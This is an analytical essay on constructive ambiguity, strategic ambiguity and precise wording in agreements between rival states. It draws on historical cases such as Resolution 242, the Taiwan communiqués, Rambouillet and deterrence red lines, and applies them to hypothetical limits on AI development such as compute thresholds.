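# Constructive Ambiguity and Precision in Defining Restricted Activity between Rivals

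## What it means for a restriction to be vague or precise

Military rivals sometimes agree to restrict an activity that each fears the other will pursue, such as testing nuclear weapons or placing arms in orbit. Their negotiators then have to define the restricted activity, which is whatever the agreement bans or limits. The definition can be precise, down to a number and a method of counting, or it can be vague. Negotiators sometimes choose vague wording on purpose, because two governments that disagree about the details may still both be able to sign it. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. Critics reply that it only postpones the disagreement until after the signing, when each side can accuse the other of cheating. This old dispute has returned as governments consider limits on artificial intelligence (AI).

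Suppose that two rival states sign a text whose only clause is "neither side shall develop dangerous AI." Three years later, one of them has a system that finds unknown flaws in software and writes programs to exploit them. Its government says that "dangerous" meant AI that its makers cannot control, and that this system follows orders. The second government insists that the word plainly covered anything able to shut down a country's power grid, whoever gives the orders. The first government then points to its rival's laboratories, where work on a far more capable model is under way. The second government answers that this is research, and that "develop" meant bringing a finished system into service. Both governments' readings fit the words, and each may have sincerely held its own when it signed.

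### Ambiguous, vague, general and silent

"Develop" in this clause is ambiguous because it has two distinct readings and the text does not settle which one applies. *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (Pehar 2005), a study of language in peace negotiations, gives the example "The spy put out the torch", which can mean that the spy extinguished the torch or displayed it. A reader of an ambiguous sentence knows the possible meanings and that they are incompatible, but cannot tell from the context which one the writer intended.

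A restriction on "dangerous" weapons is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall, for example, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and further measurement will not settle the question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites research in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle and also contradicted their own answers. A government that changes its mind about a borderline weapon may therefore be honest, though its rival will find that hard to believe.

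Ambiguity and vagueness need different repairs. A speaker can clarify an ambiguous word by saying which of its ordinary meanings they intended, but cannot make a vague word precise this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. The speaker has to stipulate a new, sharper concept, which we judge by its simplicity, usefulness and closeness to existing usage, not by its truth. A numerical limit in a treaty is a stipulation of this kind, because negotiators choose the number rather than discover that danger begins there.

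Vagueness also lets a state advance by small steps. If a one-day-old human is a child, and one more day never turns a child into a non-child, then a hundred-year-old is a child. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. Similarly, if one AI system is not dangerous, a slightly more capable one is presumably not dangerous either. A state can repeat that argument with each new model while its rival struggles to say which step it should have objected to.

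A term can be general without being vague. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water applies to explosions of every size, yet *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates it as quite precise. In everyday speech, however, "vague" can simply mean "very broad", so a negotiator who complains that a proposed ban is too vague may really mean that it forbids too much.

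A restriction can also be silent about an activity, which is different from being vague about it. The invented clause doesn't mention buying a dangerous system from a third country or stealing one. The two sides therefore have no wording on these acts to interpret, but they can still argue about whether the agreement's purpose covers them.

Scholars differ on where to draw the line between vagueness and ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity, in which one expression corresponds to many more precise ones. The distinction still matters in practice, because a drafter can write down two readings and choose between them but cannot do that with a continuous range of meanings.

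### Constructive and strategic ambiguity

The phrase "constructive ambiguity" is usually credited to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state who mediated between Egypt and Israel after their war of October 1973. Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army near Suez. The UN Security Council demanded that Israel return to the lines of 22 October, which would have ended the encirclement, but Israel refused. On 11 November the two sides signed a six-point agreement in which they promised to begin discussions at once to settle "the question of the return to the October 22 positions", within the framework of an agreement on separating their forces. The talks continued, although Egyptian negotiators read this as a demand that Israel go back to those lines and Israeli negotiators read it as a commitment to negotiate a separation of forces, with no specific duty to go back.

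In constructive ambiguity, as Pehar describes it, one party focuses on one possible meaning of a provision and the other party on another, and both hope, at least for the time being, that the provision contains enough to satisfy them. Despite the name, the term they use need not be ambiguous in the strict sense. Negotiators can get the same result from a vague term, as they did with "peaceful purposes" for outer space. That phrase counts as constructive ambiguity because they left the wording open on purpose, so that parties who disagreed could all accept it.

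Kissinger objected to some uses of unclear language. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, which Pehar quotes, he complained that the Soviet Union used its opponents' legitimate vocabulary in a distorted sense, so the West never faced a clear-cut issue and hesitated.

A state uses strategic ambiguity when it makes a threat but deliberately doesn't say what would lead it to act, or how it would act. A government might warn that it will respond if its rival goes "too far" with AI, and refuse to explain what "too far" means. The rival has signed nothing, and the government can make its warning clearer or vaguer whenever it likes. Strategic ambiguity is meant to keep the other side unsure, whereas constructive ambiguity lets each side feel reasonably sure that it got what it wanted. The Moscow analyst Mikhail Troitskiy made a similar distinction in YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign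 Relations*. In his view, a state that hides its goals and plans adds to unpredictability and risk, but ambiguity can do good when the parties practise it by consent.

### Precision, rules and standards

Abbott and colleagues treat precision as one of three dimensions of how legally developed an international agreement is. Obligation is the degree to which the commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is the degree to which the rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, permit or forbid. Delegation is the degree to which third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply the rules. An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another. The US–Soviet arms control treaties were binding and precise, but no outside body had much authority over them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding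 but moderately precise. Two rivals who cannot agree on a treaty could therefore still put exact limits into a political statement.

Abbott and colleagues propose a scale of precision for provisions. Those at the top leave only narrow questions of interpretation. Those further down leave the parties broad discretion, and those at the bottom are so loose that nobody can determine whether a state is complying. One of their examples of a vague commitment is Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the parties are to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race. They regard such wording as generally deliberate rather than a failure of drafting.

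Lawyers make a related distinction between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard. A community that writes a rule decides in advance which conduct is unacceptable. If it writes a standard, it usually leaves a court to decide afterwards, on the facts of each case. Standards are workable in domestic law because there are courts to apply them, and because each judgment makes the next one more predictable. The US ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" has worked this way for more than a century. Such courts are rare between states. A standard like "Neither side shall develop dangerous AI" would have no judge, and as Abbott and colleagues observe, the actors who interpret an imprecise norm are mostly the ones whose conduct it is supposed to govern.

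A precise rule does not always restrain more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their normal speed. An instruction to drive slowly brings them down to 40, but a limit of 55 does not require them to slow down at all. Precise drafting can also create exceptions and loopholes. Still, they generally expect that loose wording invites each state to read it in its own interest when no third party has the power to interpret it.

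### How a term acquires meaning after the signing

A vague treaty term still has meaning, because the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out rules for interpreting it. Under Article 31, the "General rule of interpretation", an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. If the preamble to the treaty containing the invented AI clause referred only to systems escaping human control, the government whose hacking system stayed under human control would have the better argument.

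A treaty term that was vague at signing can become more precise over the years if both sides act as though they understand it in the same way. The *Comment on the ILC Draft Conclusions* explains that Article 31(3) directs interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means. Later practice has the same standing if it shows that the parties agree on a reading. Failing to protest is weaker evidence. *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, covers treaties that have an expert committee. If the committee announces its reading of a term, a party's silence may not be presumed to mean acceptance.

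Article 32 of the convention lets interpreters use supplementary means, mainly the record of the negotiations. That record helps little when the negotiators deliberately left a term open, because it will show that the sides intended different things. Article 33 covers treaties with authentic texts in more than one language, where a word may have a broader meaning in one version than in another.

All of this applies to treaties. The convention does not cover an understanding, meaning a political statement of shared intent without legal force, and the statements that the United States and China have made on AI are of this kind. In 2026 the International Law Commission provisionally defined such a text as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law; Santalova (2026) reproduces the definition in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research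 Assistants*. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, a statement on behalf of the committee that drafted the definition, reports that some members thought a non-binding agreement could still serve as evidence of how states read an existing treaty, which is why the definition includes the words "as such". Abbott and colleagues add that non-binding declarations can, with time, shape what states expect of one another and lead to harder agreements. The wording of a modest first text may therefore still matter after the occasion for it has passed.

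### Words, measurement and consequences

Like a speed limit, an agreement between rivals has a stated limit, a way to measure compliance, and a penalty for violations. Each can be precise or imprecise independently of the others.

A restriction can be precisely worded but hard to measure, as a limit on training compute would be. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A ban on training any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be precise, but the operations take place inside the other side's data centres, so an outsider has to estimate them. Suppose a rival runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The total is about 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is legal, if the training run uses 30% of the chips' capacity, but 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>,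 a violation, if it uses 50%. An observer who knows the number of chips but not how much of their capacity was used cannot tell whether the rival broke the ban.

Better verification, meaning better ways for one party to check whether another keeps to an agreement, could close that gap, but it could not make the word "dangerous" precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases in which the question is clear but we lack the means to answer it from cases in which the question itself is incomplete. Inspectors or meters would help with an uncertain compute estimate, which is a case of the first kind. A borderline case of "dangerous" is of the second kind, so even the best inspectors could establish all the facts and still be unable to say whether the word applies.

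The term "automated AI research" is closer to "dangerous" in this respect. It refers to AI systems designing and building their successors with little or no human work. Many people directly fear this process, in which each generation of AI speeds up the next, whereas compute is only an ingredient. But "little" has borderline cases. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments while a few people choose the goals and approve the results, reasonable observers could disagree about whether the project is automated AI research.

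A restriction can also be vague or precise about what happens when it is broken. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban that allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. As Abbott and colleagues note, each party judges this for itself. A treaty can therefore set detailed limits but leave the response to a breach almost completely open. A red line, with which a state threatens a penalty or an attack if a threshold is crossed, can instead combine a definite punishment with a vague threshold.

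### Four positions

Advocates of constructive ambiguity argue that loose wording lets rivals reach agreements that exact wording would prevent, and settle the details once they trust each other more. Advocates of a vague deterrent threshold argue that a state that threatens to punish an activity should not reveal exactly where the line is, because a rival who knows will go right up to it. Those who favour precise definitions reply that vague terms only postpone the dispute and lead to accusations of cheating that nobody can resolve. Others would write a broad ban, defined by the purpose of an activity, and attach precise lists that the parties can amend as the technology changes.

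## The case for vague wording as a way to reach agreement

Advocates of constructive ambiguity think the alternative to a vague agreement is usually no agreement. If the wording is loose enough, each government can present the text at home as a gain by pointing to a reading that favours it. The two governments can then start cooperating where they agree. The disputed point stays open, and advocates hope it will be easier to settle in ten or twenty years, after both sides have benefited from the deal.

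### Taiwan and the verb "acknowledge"

When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States still recognised the government in Taiwan as the government of all China and had a treaty to defend it. Beijing regarded Taiwan as a Chinese province. No plain statement of who owned the island could have satisfied both Nixon and his hosts. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the joint statement that ended the visit, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and says that it does not challenge this position.

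A government can acknowledge that people maintain something without agreeing with them, because it is only reporting their opinion. In 1972, both Chinese governments did maintain that there was one China, since the government in Taiwan claimed the mainland too. The United States therefore committed itself to not disputing that claim, but it did not agree that Taiwan belonged to the People's Republic.

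The Chinese text of 1972 used *renshi dao*, which means roughly "to be aware". In 1979, when the two countries opened diplomatic relations, the Chinese version of their communiqué translated "acknowledges" as *chengren*, which can also mean "admit" or "recognise". The same document uses *chengren* for US recognition of the Beijing government. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the Senate that Washington treated the English text as binding, but a Chinese reader could still conclude that the United States had accepted Beijing's claim.

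This wording succeeded by the advocates' measure. The two countries exchanged embassies and now trade on an enormous scale, and neither had to renounce its position. But the dispute remains unresolved after more than fifty years. It is also hard to tell how much the wording has contributed to the peace, since the United States has armed Taiwan throughout and refuses to say whether it would fight for the island.

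Another communiqué, in August 1982, did restrict an activity, and its loose wording worked less well. The United States stated that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, leading "over a period of time" to a final resolution. It set no end date, and a month earlier it had assured Taiwan orally that it had not agreed to one. In 1992 the United States approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighter aircraft to Taiwan. China protested that the sale broke the communiqué, which US officials denied. Governments can leave the status of an island open for decades because nobody has to decide it on any given day, but they do have to decide whether each arms sale goes ahead.

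### Withdrawal "from territories"

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242 unanimously in November 1967, five months after a war in which Israel captured the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. The Arab states and the Soviet Union wanted Israel to leave all of this land. Israel and the United States wanted room to revise the pre-war lines. The English text calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because it omits "the" before "territories", Israel could read the phrase as meaning only some of them. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from the occupied territories", implying all of them. Those who prefer the English reading reply that French often requires an article where English does not.

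Pehar traces the ambiguity to two principles that seemed hard to reconcile at the time: states may not acquire territory by war, and every state has a right to live within secure and recognised borders. The resolution was also so short that it did not specify which party should take which steps. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, reportedly said in 1969 that he would keep negotiating on the basis of the resolution only for appearance's sake and to please the United States. Egypt and Israel fought again in 1973.

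Six years after that war, however, Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty that refers to Resolution 242 and provides for a complete Israeli withdrawal from Sinai. The vague text had given them a common starting point, and once both wanted a settlement, they agreed on exact lines. Israel and Syria never agreed on such lines for the Golan Heights, and the future of the West Bank is still in dispute.

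### Why lasting agreements take longer to negotiate

Fearon's (1998) model in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* helps explain why exact terms can take so long to agree. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and then have to keep the one they chose. Both prefer either deal to none, but State 1 does better under deal *x* and State 2 under deal *y*. The bargaining is a war of attrition, in which each state holds out, forgoing the benefits of a deal, until one gives in. Afterwards, each is tempted to cheat for a short-term gain, but the threat of retaliation deters it.

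Many political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because future retaliation then matters more. Fearon accepts this for the second stage but finds the opposite effect in the first. The longer a deal will bind, the more it is worth holding out for the better version. If *r* is the rate at which states discount the future, the prize for winning is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r*, which grows as *r* falls. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what the two states lose each year without a deal. If neither gives in at once, the average wait in years is

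(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses 5 units a year without a deal, and gains 1 a year under the deal it prefers and 0 under the other. The average wait for a deal is one year at a discount rate of 10% and two years at 5%, when both states care more about the future. A limited term shortens the wait, because states have little reason to spend time fighting over gains from cooperation that will soon run out. Fearon's real cases include the Uruguay Round of trade talks, where the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. In his view, they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

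Under Fearon's formula, vague wording might shorten the wait for agreement, though he does not propose it as a remedy. A vague clause does not permanently award the disputed benefit to either side, so the side that accepts it gives up less, and the gap between *x* and *y* narrows. If the better deal in his example were worth 0.75 and the worse one 0.25, the average wait at a 10% discount rate would fall from a year to just under six months. If the parties also expect to reopen the clause later, a bad result will bind them for a shorter time.

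Fearon also argues that states that expect to be unable to detect or punish cheating have no incentive to bargain seriously, and predicts that some of them will "commit" to vague agreements for other political purposes. A quick signature may therefore mean that the negotiators found a way around a hard dispute, or that neither government expects the text to make any difference. Even in the first case, a clause that is easy for the parties to accept may also offer them little.

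### An experiment with vague messages

If two people can both gain by coordinating but one would gain more, it can help not to tell them which one. Agranov and Schotter (2012), in *Ignorance Is Bliss*, tested this on 279 students at New York University. Without talking, paired players each chose to meet at either the Empire State Building or the less famous AXA building, and they usually earned nothing if they chose differently. A hidden number with four possible values determined the payoffs. One value gave the game a single best outcome, and the other three are the relevant ones here. When the number was 2, each player earned 9 at either building. When it was 1, one player earned 5 and the other 8 at the Empire State Building, and the amounts were reversed at the AXA building. When it was 3, the split was 13 and 10.

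An announcer told both players something about the number before they chose. In some sessions the announcer was a computer that gave the exact number in half the rounds and a less informative message in the other half. The table shows how often the pairs met at the Empire State Building, which was the obvious choice.

| What the players heard | Pairs meeting at the Empire State Building |
|---|---|
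| The exact number, with equal payoffs | 81% |
| The exact number, with unequal payoffs | 33% (number 1), 41% (number 3) |
| "x is 1, 2 or 3", last five rounds | 78% |
| "x is low", last five rounds | 74% |
| "x is low", last five rounds, average payoffs slightly unequal | 49% |

Players who knew that the payoffs were unequal often failed to meet, even though both lost by it. The less exact messages hid the inequality, because the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, the value at which both players earned the same. In other sessions, students acted as announcers and were paid the sum of the two players' earnings. Of the announcers whose strategy Agranov and Schotter could classify, half (17) ended up concealing the unequal cases. Nine of the 17 had started by telling the truth and changed after seeing pairs fail to meet. Groups with a concealing announcer earned an average of 449 tokens, compared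 with 375 for the others.

The result supports the advocates less than it first appears to. The word "low" was vague only at the beginning, and in the first fifteen rounds it gave no significant advantage over exact numbers. It helped once the players had learned that it always meant 1, 2 or 3, and by then it was a general term with a shared meaning. The experiment also differs from real negotiations, because the announcer was neutral and the players did not know which of them stood to gain, whereas negotiators choose their own words and usually know which reading suits them.

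The last row of the table comes from a version in which the possible numbers were 1, 1.5, 3 and 4. After hearing "low", one player could expect to earn about 8.3 and the other about 8.8, and this small difference removed most of the benefit. Uncertainty helped much only when the players expected to earn equal amounts, and a weak state negotiating with a strong one may not expect an equal outcome.

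### Arguing inside a shared framework

Some legal theorists defend vague wording because it lets states keep debating what a treaty requires after they sign it. Papić (2021), in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, argues that obedience is only part of what law is for, in reply to critics who say vague law makes non-compliance easy to excuse. Those who favour precise definitions also cite evidence that states neglect loosely worded duties. Papić draws on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that law also sustains a culture of argument, in which people dispute what a rule means and must give reasons others can examine. She also draws on the international lawyer Monica Hakimi's idea that such disputes help hold a community of states together even when they settle nothing. A government that defends its conduct by interpreting a treaty still treats the treaty as binding.

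Her main example is Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A firm duty to disarm would probably have led the nuclear powers to leave the treaty or ignore it. The looser duty keeps them in and gives the states without nuclear weapons a recognised ground for complaint, which they cite when they refuse further non-proliferation obligations. The International Court of Justice went further in 1996 and read the article as a duty to achieve disarmament, but that did not settle what the nuclear powers must do. Papić adopts Hakimi's view that the continuing argument helps preserve an uneasy balance.

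Papić's other example is Security Council Resolution 2249, which the Council adopted unanimously after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. It called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. The Council usually uses that phrase to authorise military force, but here it did not authorise any. Russia was relying on the consent of the Syrian government, while the United States, Britain and France claimed self-defence. Syria considered the Western strikes unlawful. All of them could support the text without giving up their legal theories. The wording was useful against a common enemy, but it lent political approval to what each was already doing and restrained none of them. Two rivals who want to limit each other's weapons would gain nothing from wording that worked the same way.

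Papić thinks that international law should aim to be clear, and she defends indeterminate rules only where differing interests or the complexity of the subject rule out clear ones. Arguments over what such rules mean must also stay within the other rules and principles of international law. She considers it more dangerous for a government to offer hardly any legal justification, as the US did when it recognized Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights in 2019, than to offer a self-serving interpretation. Going to court does not always settle a dispute either. In 1997, the International Court of Justice found that Hungary and Slovakia had both acted unlawfully in their dispute over a system of dams on the Danube, and sent them back to negotiate. Papić reports that more than twenty years later they still had not agreed on a solution.

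### "Disciplined ambiguity" in nuclear arms control

In March 2026 Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon proposed a form of deliberate vagueness for nuclear weapons in Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces, had just ended, and they argue that its equal ceilings suited two roughly equal powers but no longer work. China has gone from about 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 and could have 1,000 by 2030. No set of equal numbers satisfies all three countries, because the United States will not accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, and Russia and China will not accept limits that hold their combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France.

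Nelson and O'Hanlon would therefore replace legally binding ceilings with political benchmarks for total forces, which would discourage large increases without forbidding all growth. Governments would exchange data and announce their plans, and monitors would check whether each country's forces were broadly consistent with its plans instead of verifying an exact count. The arrangement would also cover shorter-range weapons and missile defences, and would start as parallel declarations. Nelson and O'Hanlon call this "disciplined ambiguity", and it is meant to limit uncertainty so that military planners do not have to assume the worst.

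The term may mislead a reader who has Resolution 242 in mind, because the Brookings proposal does not rely on a clause that each side can read as it likes. It keeps the limit vague, leaving some doubt about the size of each arsenal, but asks governments to disclose more than they otherwise would. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, also puts inspections and information sharing ahead of numerical limits, but wants them in a binding treaty between the United States and Russia.

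### Whether the stronger party chooses the meaning

When two parties disagree about an open term and no court can decide, the more powerful one may act on its own reading. The psychologist Herbert Kelman made this criticism of the 1993 Oslo declaration between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. In a passage that Pehar quotes, he observed that the negotiators left the text ambiguous to make agreement possible, and that the ambiguities then favoured the stronger party, which was better placed to resolve them.

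Pehar's own example is the conference at Rambouillet, near Paris, in February 1999, where Western and Russian mediators tried to settle the future of Kosovo. The Kosovo Albanians wanted a referendum on independence, which the Serbian delegation rejected. The mediators proposed that after three years an international meeting should work out a final settlement "on the basis of the will of the people", among other things. Each side was supposed to find its own position in the phrase. Neither was satisfied, and the United States then privately assured the Albanians that it meant a referendum. Another chapter would have given the head of an international mission the final say on what the civilian provisions meant, and Pehar thinks the Serbs regarded that mission as hostile. They rejected the draft, follow-up talks in Paris failed in March, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia five days later. Other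 disputes also divided the conference, so the phrase alone did not cause the war, but it could hardly reassure a government that expected its opponents to interpret it.

The water annex of the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, two states of unequal power, raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008) identifies several kinds of deliberate ambiguity in the annex. Some let each government present the treaty differently at home to defuse opposition, as the advocates predict. Others left room to change the allocation of water in a future crisis without renegotiating the treaty. The annex had no rule for sharing a shortage in a drought. When a severe drought came in 1999, Israel announced that it would deliver less water, Jordan protested, and the two governments had to work out a settlement. The treaty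 survived, so the flexibility Fischhendler describes was real, but Jordan had to bargain for its water during the drought.

Defenders answer that a stronger party also tends to get its way over exact terms. In Fearon's model, when neither state knows how much the other would lose without a deal, the one that would lose less holds out longer and is more likely to get the version it prefers. A weak state that insists on precision may therefore end up with exact terms that favor its rival, whereas a vague clause would let it argue for a better interpretation later. The critics' best reply is that a weak state can at least see what it would give up under an exact text and refuse to sign.

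Pehar rejects the idea that ambiguity always serves the strong. He thinks a weaker party can sometimes exploit it too, and Resolution 242 may be an example. In his view, such exploitation works only when the other side fails to recognise an ambiguous term and respond to it sensibly. He would treat an open term as the start of a dialogue in which each side has to defend the beliefs behind its reading. Judging by Rambouillet, this requires that both parties know the term is open, that no mediator privately promises one of them a particular meaning, and that neither expects its opponent to decide what the term means.

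Vague wording can fail even when both sides agree to it. Troitskiy's YaleGlobal article lists the Minsk agreement on eastern Ukraine among the cases in which the parties used ambiguity together and benefited. After signing it, Kyiv and Moscow spent years disputing which steps had to come first, and Russia invaded in 2022. Pehar concedes that the kind of dialogue he recommends will not be quick. The delay matters most when the vague term is supposed to restrain something that one side is doing during the talks. A state that can keep building the disputed weapon while it negotiates already has most of what its own reading of the term would give it.

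## The case for leaving a deterrent threshold vague

A government that fears a rival's activity can threaten the rival with a penalty instead of negotiating. Under strategic ambiguity, the government leaves the rival to guess what would trigger the penalty, what the penalty would be, or both.

Washington's refusal to say whether it would fight for Taiwan is the best-known example of a vague deterrent threshold. The United States ended its defence treaty with the island at the start of 1980. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including a boycott or embargo, would be "of grave concern to the United States", and the president and Congress would then decide on "appropriate action".

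### Why a state might keep its line secret

Taiwan shows how a rival that knows where the line is could feel free to do anything short of crossing it. Suppose Washington promised to fight if Chinese troops landed on Taiwan's main island, and in no other case. Beijing would learn that it could blockade the island, or seize the small Taiwanese-held islands near its own coast, without risking war with the United States. As long as Washington doesn't say when it would fight, Beijing has to allow for the chance that any of these steps would bring in the US Navy. The doubt is also meant to restrain Taipei. A Taiwanese government that felt certain of American protection might declare independence, and China has threatened to answer that with force.

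A declared line also commits the government that declares it. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the "commitment trap" in a 2000 article about US threats to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. If an enemy ignored such a threat, the president would feel pressure to carry it out to protect the country's credibility, even if conventional weapons would serve better.

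Vague wording only partly avoids the trap. The doctrine Sagan criticised was already vague, and its defenders called it "calculated ambiguity". In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, among other acts. Bush had privately decided against nuclear retaliation. Iraq burned the oil fields but did not use chemical weapons, so Bush never had to hold to that decision under the pressure of a gas attack. President Barack Obama's red line in Syria was also vague. In 2012 he described it as "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", but critics still held him to it when the Syrian government killed large numbers of people with sarin a year later.

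A state can be vague about the penalty while being fairly clear about the line. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. He named the forbidden weapons but did not say what he would do. The warning failed to keep the missiles out, but it left him free to choose a naval blockade over an air strike. US policy on Taiwan is partly like this. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on AI deterrence by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Taiwan as its worked example and identifies the start of a large-scale attack as an implicit red line, despite the official ambiguity. Beijing can be fairly sure that this is the act Washington most wants to prevent, but it has more reason to doubt how Washington would respond to an attack and how it would treat a blockade.

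### When doubt restrains a rival and when it does not

A small example shows when hiding the threshold helps. A rival chooses a level *x* of some activity, between 0 and 1, and gains *x*. If *x* exceeds the threshold, the rival also loses *L*.

Suppose first that everyone knows the line is at 0.6. The rival can stop there and keep 0.6, or go to 1 and end up with 1 − *L*. It stops if *L* is at least 0.4.

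Now suppose that the rival knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The average position is still 0.6, so any change in its behaviour comes from the doubt alone. If it goes to a level *x* in this range, the chance that it has passed the line is (*x* − 0.2)/0.8, and its average payoff is

*x* − *L*(*x* − 0.2)/0.8.

Each further step of 0.1 gains the rival 0.1 but raises the chance of the penalty by 12.5 percentage points, an average loss of 0.125*L*. When *L* is more than 0.8, the loss from each step exceeds the gain, so the rival stops at 0.2. When *L* is less than 0.8, the gain exceeds the loss, so the rival goes all the way to 1 and accepts the penalty.

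| Loss *L* | Line known to be at 0.6 | Line anywhere from 0.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | goes to 1 | goes to 1 |
| 0.6 | stops at 0.6 | goes to 1 |
| 0.9 | stops at 0.6 | stops at 0.2 |

The vague threshold restrains the rival much more than the known one when the penalty is large, but when the penalty is moderate, between 0.4 and 0.8, it fails to restrain a rival that a known threshold would have restrained. The rival in the middle row can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by staying at 0.2. It does better by going to 1, where it keeps 0.4 after the penalty of 0.6.

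The effect of vagueness depends on how wide the range of doubt is. If the deterring state lets the rival know that the line is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the rival stops at 0.5 whenever *L* is more than 0.5. The deterring state gets a little more restraint than it would from a known line, and needs only a slightly larger penalty. An advocate of vagueness might do better to defend a narrow range of doubt like this than complete silence.

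The example assumes above all that the penalty is certain once the rival crosses the line. If the rival expects only an even chance of punishment, *L* counts for half as much. Deterrence then requires a penalty of at least 0.8 if the line is known and more than 1.6 if it is vague, which is more than the rival could gain. A vague threshold may also create this doubt, because a state that never said where its line was can avoid a fight by denying that anyone crossed it.

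The example also assumes that the deterring state can see how far the rival has gone, and that the rival knows the range, chooses its level once, and keeps its gains after being penalized. It treats the rival as caring only about its average payoff, but a more cautious rival would make the same choices. Stopping at 0.2 and going to 1 both have certain outcomes, so caution does not favor the lower level.

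### Lines that both sides can see

Much of the vagueness in deterrence is unintended, because no government can work out its response to every contingency in advance. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a commitment as less a policy than a prediction of what a government will decide when the time comes. He writes that in May 1950 nobody could confidently have guessed whether the United States would defend South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war. That autumn, China tried to warn that it would fight if American forces occupied all of North Korea, but Washington either missed the message or didn't believe it. Schelling doesn't claim to know what the Americans would have done if they had understood, except that they would not have left their forces so exposed.

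Schelling valued lines that an opponent can recognise without a long explanation. In his example, the United States has to defend California because no one would believe its promise to fight for Texas if it had given California up. A homeland can serve as such a line only if its definition is absolute. Once a state adds protectorates and half-members, its rival can ask how much each one matters. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Schelling applied the same reasoning to weapons. The armies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other, and he thought it mattered that "no gas" is a simple rule. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

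A government cannot draw such lines wherever it likes. Schelling doubted that the United States could make the Philippines or Greece look like part of the homeland, even by admitting them as states. The Taiwan Strait provides the kind of line he had in mind, because an army either lands on the far side or does not. There is no such line for an additional naval patrol or a longer customs inspection.

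Schelling also described how an intruder can get around a threat by starting on a scale too small to provoke a reaction and then advancing by degrees, so that no step is sudden enough to trigger the promised response. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the method's usual name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the 1940s of cutting off pieces of his rivals' parties "like slices of salami".

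In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Dan Altman (2015) collected every case since 1918 in which one state seized territory from another by fait accompli, taking the land first and leaving its opponent to accept the loss or escalate. States gained land this way far more often than by threatening an opponent into handing it over. Two-thirds of the seizures were in gray areas, either along ambiguous borders or on islands awkwardly placed between two countries. Altman concludes that crises are often contests to advance without attacking. In the Berlin blockade of 1948, one of his two detailed cases, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways without firing on anyone. The Western powers then flew over the blockade, which left Moscow to decide whether to shoot first.

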